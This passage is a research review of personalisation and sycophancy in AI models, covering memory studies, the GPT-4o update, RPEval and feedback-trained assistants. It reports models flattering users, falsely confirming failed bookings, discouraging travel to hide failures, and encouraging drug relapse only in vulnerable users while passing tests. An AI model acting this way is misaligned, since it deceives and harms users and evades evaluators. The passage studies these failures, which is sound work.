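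People tended to prefer short plans and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. They also trusted familiar methods. One question asked how many three-pointers a basketball player averaged per game if she scored 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-point baskets in each. Most people preferred a plan that used the season's totals and divided at the end, but only 30% of those who followed it got the right answer on their first try. Everyone who followed the other plan, which started with the points per game, got the answer.

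Six reward models did little better than the participants, picking the more helpful plan between 51% and 60% of the time. A GPT-4o agent that carried out the plans as a simulated user was not a reliable substitute for real users either. The plan that worked better for the agent was also the better one for people on 57% of the maths questions and 63% of the trivia questions.

Balepur and colleagues recommend training assistants on what happens when people use their answers. This is expensive, and harder for tasks such as writing, which have no correct answer to check against. They also warn that an assistant trained only on results could become paternalistic. Some people may reasonably accept a slower method because they find it more pleasant.

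Planorama is better evidence that adapting to preferences can be useless than that it does harm. Giving everyone the more popular plan would have meant the worse plan on 129 questions and the better one on slightly more.

### Agreement that grows with context

Approval can do more damage when people want to hear that they are right. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether information about a user makes assistants more sycophantic, meaning that they agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask an assistant, sending an average of 90 messages each.

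The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each dilemma ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?". The models answered without context, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile that a language model had extracted from those conversations. Another model counted an answer as sycophantic only if it never suggested that the user had done something wrong. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers 81.5% of the time.

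The table shows how often each model gave sycophantic answers without context and the estimated change, in percentage points, when it had information about a user.

| Model | No context | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
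| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |

Gemini 2.5 Pro told three users in ten that they had done nothing wrong when it had no memory profile, and roughly three in four when it had one. It is unclear how much of this increase came from knowing the user, because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information in the profile. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference.

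Some models also became more agreeable after reading synthetic conversations, which covered facts and writing tasks and had nothing to do with the user. Sycophancy rose by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. The Llama figures are the least reliable because the researchers had to discard 38% of the student conversations and 55% of the synthetic ones, which made the model produce gibberish. Jain suggests in MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

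A stranger's profile would have been a useful control, as it was when Shin and colleagues gave agents the history of a different user.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) also found that memory systems made models more sycophantic than plain chat histories did, across three memory systems and five models. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from conversations. One proposed remedy is to include the assistant's side of the conversation, which may help because a memory that records only the user's beliefs would omit any correction the assistant gave.

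### Mirroring political views

Jain and colleagues tested political mirroring separately. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration and taxes. Each student compared an answer the model wrote with access to the student's conversations with one it wrote without them, and rated on a four-point scale how close each answer came to their own views.

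Access to the conversations made no significant difference on average, but answers moved closer to a student's views when the model could work out what those views were. The researchers had each model describe the student's politics, then asked the student how accurate the description was. Answers scored about a quarter to half a point higher when the model had described the student's views very accurately than when it had declined to guess them.

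Mirroring therefore seems to depend on a model of the user, unlike general agreeableness. Whether it does harm depends on the request. *PersistBench* (2026) counts an answer as sycophantic only if the question deserves a neutral, factual answer whatever the user believes. By that test, an assistant should not change its account of what a tax law does to suit the user. A request for one possible policy is less clear-cut, since many answers are reasonable and people may want one they can support. The study did not measure whether the mirrored answers changed anyone's beliefs.

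The result for GPT 5.1 suggests that assistants can have a user's history without becoming more agreeable, at least with this kind of memory. Jain and colleagues recommend that an assistant select only the details relevant to the task, show users which memories it used, and let them turn personalisation down. An assistant could also compare its answer with one written without memory, and reconsider if the answer with memory is more flattering.

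### The GPT-4o update

In the best-known case of sycophancy in a product, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 and withdrew the new version within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This behaviour did not require a model of the individual user.

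OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.58 to 0.50. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.65 to 0.55. Only the weights have changed, and the users' ratings may still be useful for catching answers that failed completely.

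The update also changed how the model used memory. OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a general effect. Its account doesn't include separate results for each change, so outsiders cannot check how much each one contributed.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. It finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

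A trial of this kind measures whether people like the answers, so it would favour a flattering model for the same reason training did. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The company later said it would test for sycophancy before each launch and would block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the figures looked good.

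### Preferences applied where they do not belong

An assistant can also misuse an accurate memory without trying to please anybody. If the parent from the earlier examples needs a restaurant in Lisbon for a dinner with clients, an assistant that remembers the toddler may suggest places with high chairs.

Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, built a test of this problem called RPEval. Each item pairs a request with a stored preference, and the model has to decide between three ways of using the preference:

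- **Ignore** it, as with the client dinner.
- Let it **support** a general answer, for example by adding a playground to a list of sights.
- Let it **dominate**, as when the parent wants a hotel for the family.

Language models generated the items, and people checked the 953 in the final test set. The table shows how often people and models chose correctly when there was one stored preference.

| | Should ignore | Should support | Should dominate | Overall |
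|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% | 38% |

The models were told to judge whether the preference applied, but they rarely ignored one that did not apply. When several preferences were stored, people classified all of them correctly for 73% of requests, while no model did so for more than 6%.

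Feng and colleagues also examined the models' full answers and sorted the errors into five types:

| Error | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Filter bubble | Offers only suggestions that fit the preference when it should have offered general ones |
| Redundant information | Gives both general and personalised suggestions when the user needs only one kind |
| Under-personalisation | Leaves out a preference that matters |
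| Low feasibility | Suggests something impractical, such as music with a strong rhythm for falling asleep |
| Verbose generation | Repeats itself, for example by restating the user's preferences |

In RPEval, filter bubbles and redundant information were common, while under-personalisation was rare. By contrast, the agents in *iPrefBench* and *ADAPTARENA* often missed preferences that mattered. Those agents had to find the preference in a long history and act on it, whereas RPEval gives the model the preference directly, which makes it easy to use and hard to disregard.

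Feng and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1, but Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest of the four models, did worst. The test also can't show how often assistants make these mistakes in everyday use, because the researchers wrote preferences to fit each of the three categories.

*OP-Bench* (2026) found a similar problem in 30 combinations of models and memory systems. Adding memory lowered scores for avoiding irrelevant, sycophantic or repetitive personalisation by 26.2% to 61.1%. Existing fixes helped little and often made the assistants worse at using relevant memories.

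### Working out whether a preference applies

Feng and colleagues' remedy, RP-Reasoner, treats the wording of a request as evidence of what the user wants. It works as follows:

1. The model lists the possible intentions behind the request, such as "any good restaurant" and "a restaurant for a toddler".
2. For each intention, it imagines what this user would have typed and compares that with the actual request.
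3. It ranks the intentions by how closely the two match.
4. It ranks them again by how likely each one is, given only what it knows about the user.
5. It adds the two ranks and acts on the intention with the lowest total.

A parent who wanted high chairs would probably not have mentioned clients, so the request fits the general intention better. This reasoning roughly follows Bayes' rule, with the stored preference as the starting belief and the wording of the request as evidence for revising it.

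On the version of RPEval with several preferences, the method raised the share of requests with every preference handled correctly from 1.3% to 24.0% for one model. The researchers also tried it on real failures from a commercial assistant:

| Method | Requests entirely right | Preferences handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 48.2% | 54.8% |
| Reminder to check whether each preference applies | 12.6% | 24.1% |
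| RP-Reasoner | 73.4% | 83.4% |

Feng and colleagues say that the method resolves about 80% of these failures, but an ordinary prompt already handled almost half of them correctly, so the improvement is smaller than that figure suggests. The sample also contains only cases in which the commercial assistant had failed, so it cannot show whether the method would make good answers worse. Simply reminding the model to be careful made the results on these cases much worse, so developers have to test even obvious fixes.

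### Learning to influence the user

In these cases the assistant misjudged or flattered its user. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines a worse problem, in which an assistant learns to influence people so that they rate it highly. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

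In one set of conversations about booking a ticket, the booking tool always failed. The user could not see this and tended to give the assistant a bad rating for admitting it, so the assistant learned to say it had made the booking. In other conversations it discouraged the user from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

Other simulated users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs. When all of them rewarded encouragement, the assistant learned to provide it. The researchers then made only 2% of users reward it and gave the assistant some background about each user. The assistant learned to encourage the vulnerable users and give the others responsible advice.

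Arithmetic shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose responsible advice earns 1 point from 98% of users and loses 1 from the rest, while encouragement does the opposite. An assistant that treats everyone alike averages 0.96 with responsible advice and −0.96 with encouragement, so training teaches it to be responsible. An assistant that can tell the two groups apart can average 1 by encouraging only the 2%. Personalisation then adds only 0.04 to its score, all of it from harming those users.

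Such an assistant is hard to detect by testing it on typical users. A model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on the tests but barely reduced the harmful advice, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, filtering stopped the false confirmations but left the assistant discouraging people from travelling, which is harder to spot.

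Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what training can produce but not how often. They did not test real users, and they acknowledge that one of their settings was unrealistic. The larger Gemma-2 models showed similar behaviour, but all the models date from 2024.

Companies have since trained on real users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot will give an answer a "Love" reaction. Its designers combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, which should limit how far the assistant goes to get those reactions. OpenAI's main reward signal set a similar limit until the GPT-4o update weakened its influence.

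In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta developed its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to increase engagement. In week-long trials with randomly sampled groups of users, seven of eight new versions raised engagement, and the largest gain in engagement depth was 19.4%. The developers tried to predict several user reactions but found this data noisy. They relied mainly on trained reviewers' judgements and used only two predicted reactions, a thumbs-up and continuing the conversation, to help select training examples. They describe using such signals in reinforcement learning as an open research question.

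As with the invented travel assistant, more engagement does not show that users were better off. A week is also too short to find out whether people later regret the time they spent.

### Preferences the assistant can change

Ratings are also a poor guide when the assistant has changed what the user wants. Assistance games assume that a person's preferences never change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models preferences that can change at every step and that the assistant's actions can affect. A person can therefore value the same action differently at different times.

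Their example is Bob, whose assistant can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob values being shown them at −100. Seeing them makes him a believer, and he then values each further showing at 100. Suppose he initially values being left alone at 0. Over ten steps, an assistant that judges each action by Bob's preferences at that moment scores −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 for converting him and 0 for leaving him alone, so it converts him.

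Judging by Bob's initial preferences avoids this, because ten conspiracy theories then score −1,000. But if Bob is already a believer when he starts using the assistant, the same rule requires it to keep showing him conspiracy theories forever, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". A therapy chatbot that followed the rule might encourage a client's unhealthy habits of thought because the client approved of them at the start.

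The mathematics alone doesn't determine which Bob the assistant should serve. If the example involved a sport that Bob expects to hate and comes to love, instead of conspiracy theories, the numbers could stay the same but the influence would seem welcome. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for the assistant. Each either permits influence that people would object to or is so cautious that the assistant can do nothing in many situations. Making the assistant plan less far ahead reduces some incentives to influence people but can create others.

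They remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other in acceptable ways without having solved this problem. As a practical precaution, an assistant could give some weight to the user's earlier instructions. In another of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then asks it to order fast food. The assistant could remind her of the first request and ask whether she has changed her mind, though it would still have to decide how hard to press.

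### What developers let users change

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy and includes honesty among its principles. Within such limits, users can adapt ChatGPT through custom instructions. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised a choice of default personalities and ways to give feedback during a conversation. It said that users should be able to change the default behaviour where this is safe and feasible, because one default could not suit 500 million people a week. Anthropic also limits personalisation, letting users allow Claude to save health information to memory but not a criminal record.

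A warmer tone is a matter of style, so an assistant can adopt one when a user asks without agreeing that the user was right to shout at a colleague. But training an assistant to be warmer may also teach it to agree more. OpenAI considered whether answers followed the Model Spec when it chose its reward signals, but the April update was still sycophantic. A written rule protects users only if the developer tests whether the assistant breaks it.

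### Separating user models from approval

To judge what caused a harm, one can ask whether it would remain if the assistant knew nothing about the individual, and whether it would remain if training did not reward approval. The evidence suggests these answers:

| Harm | If the assistant knows nothing about the individual | If training does not reward approval |
|---|---|---|
| Popular plans that work no better | Remains | Should shrink if training rewards results instead |
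| Flattery from the updated GPT-4o | Remains | Probably shrinks |
| False confirmation of a booking | Remains | Probably disappears |
| High chairs for a client dinner | Disappears | Could remain |
| Political mirroring | Mostly disappears, unless users state their views | Unknown |
| Harmful advice to a vulnerable 2% | Mostly disappears | Probably disappears |

Giving assistants information about their users caused misplaced suggestions and some of the mirroring. Rewarding assistants for users' approval caused the more serious dishonesty, including lies that would have deceived any user who couldn't see the booking fail. Harm to a small minority of users required both, because the reward gave assistants an incentive to cause harm and the information let them identify where it would be rewarded.

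The cause of the agreeableness that Jain and colleagues found with memory profiles is the hardest to identify. The models had already learned from people's judgements before they received a profile, so the profile may only have brought out a tendency that training had created. Researchers could test this by training four versions of one assistant, with and without a reward for approval and with and without information about the user. They would then need to measure how the users fared and report the results for vulnerable users separately.
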